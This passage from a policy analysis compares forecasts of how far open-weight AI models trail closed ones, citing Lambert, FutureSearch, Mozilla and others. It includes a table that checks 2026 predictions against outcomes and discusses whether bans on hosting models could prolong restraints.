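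A ban on hosting or using certain open-weight models could make a restraint last longer for some purposes, because it would affect companies that obey the law. If the restraint is meant to stop businesses from running agents without limits on their own records, such a ban could keep most of them within it for years. It would do very little against attackers, who are already breaking the law. The strongest open-weight models come from China, so only a Chinese ban on publication would delay them.

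### Forecasts of the lag

In most published forecasts, closed models keep or extend their lead. In mid-2026, Lambert predicted that American closed laboratories would clearly draw ahead, although open models would keep up on established benchmarks. Lambert cited money, computing power and what closed developers learn from people who use their agents. At about the same time, FutureSearch estimated that an open-weight model had a 35–45% chance of leading a major general index at some point in 2027, but only a 13% chance of leading it for a quarter of the year. A typical leader holds first place for about seven weeks, so an open-weight model would probably have to take it more than once to lead for that long.

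The 35–45% deserves as much attention as the 13%. An open-weight model in first place would mean a lag of zero for general ability, and restraints that depend on general ability would then stop binding. FutureSearch also reports that the best open-weight model on the voting site LMArena ranked only about 27th but was just 36 Elo points behind the leader. With that gap, voters would prefer the leader about 55% of the time, so most users would find the two models hard to tell apart.

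Evidence for a closing gap comes mainly from trend lines. Cloutier and colleagues argued in 2026 that the time open models need to catch up halves with each era. Another halving would cut the wait from the 4.8 months they measured for agents to 2.4 months. In Mozilla's September figures, open models' task lengths double faster than closed models', and if that continued, the gap would close around August 2027. The main weakness of both trends, as described above, is that they rest on very few models. Mozilla also expects the gap to reset with each release cycle.

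Some forecasts from 2026 are old enough to compare with what happened.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Many other companies will have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months | K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on cyber ranges after about 5 months |
| Interconnects, mid-2026 | Closed models will clearly draw ahead | The lag in cyber abilities had broadly held since July |
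| FutureSearch, mid-2026 | Open models may lead a major index briefly in 2027 | K3.1 Pro came fourth in October, then fell 12 points behind when the index changed |
| scaling01, July | Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027 | K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5, a near equal, on a different index |

Forecasters who gave dates in 2026 seem to have been slightly too pessimistic about open-weight models, though nearly all of the evidence comes from one company's release. Predictions that the gap would widen have been wrong for longer. Lambert was surprised that closed models hadn't increased their lead in late 2025 and early 2026 despite having much more computing power. Open-weight models haven't fully caught up either, and FutureSearch found that none had ever held first place alone on a broad index. Since 2023, a forecast that the lag would stay at three or four months would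 have been more accurate than a forecast of either widening or convergence. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged four months in early 2026, within about a month of its estimates for the years before.

Scaling01 points out that any forecast of how long followers will need depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much new AI speeds up building the next model. That speed-up is the hardest to judge from the past, because it was small for most of the time that people have measured the lag. If closed laboratories get a large boost from models they haven't released, the gap could widen faster than any of these trends imply, though followers would get some of the same boost from models they can buy or download.

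The effects of the new chip rule and the funding problems that Lambert expects should appear during 2027. With Lambert's delay of three to nine months, a developer that lost money or computing power in November 2026 would start to fall behind between February and August 2027.
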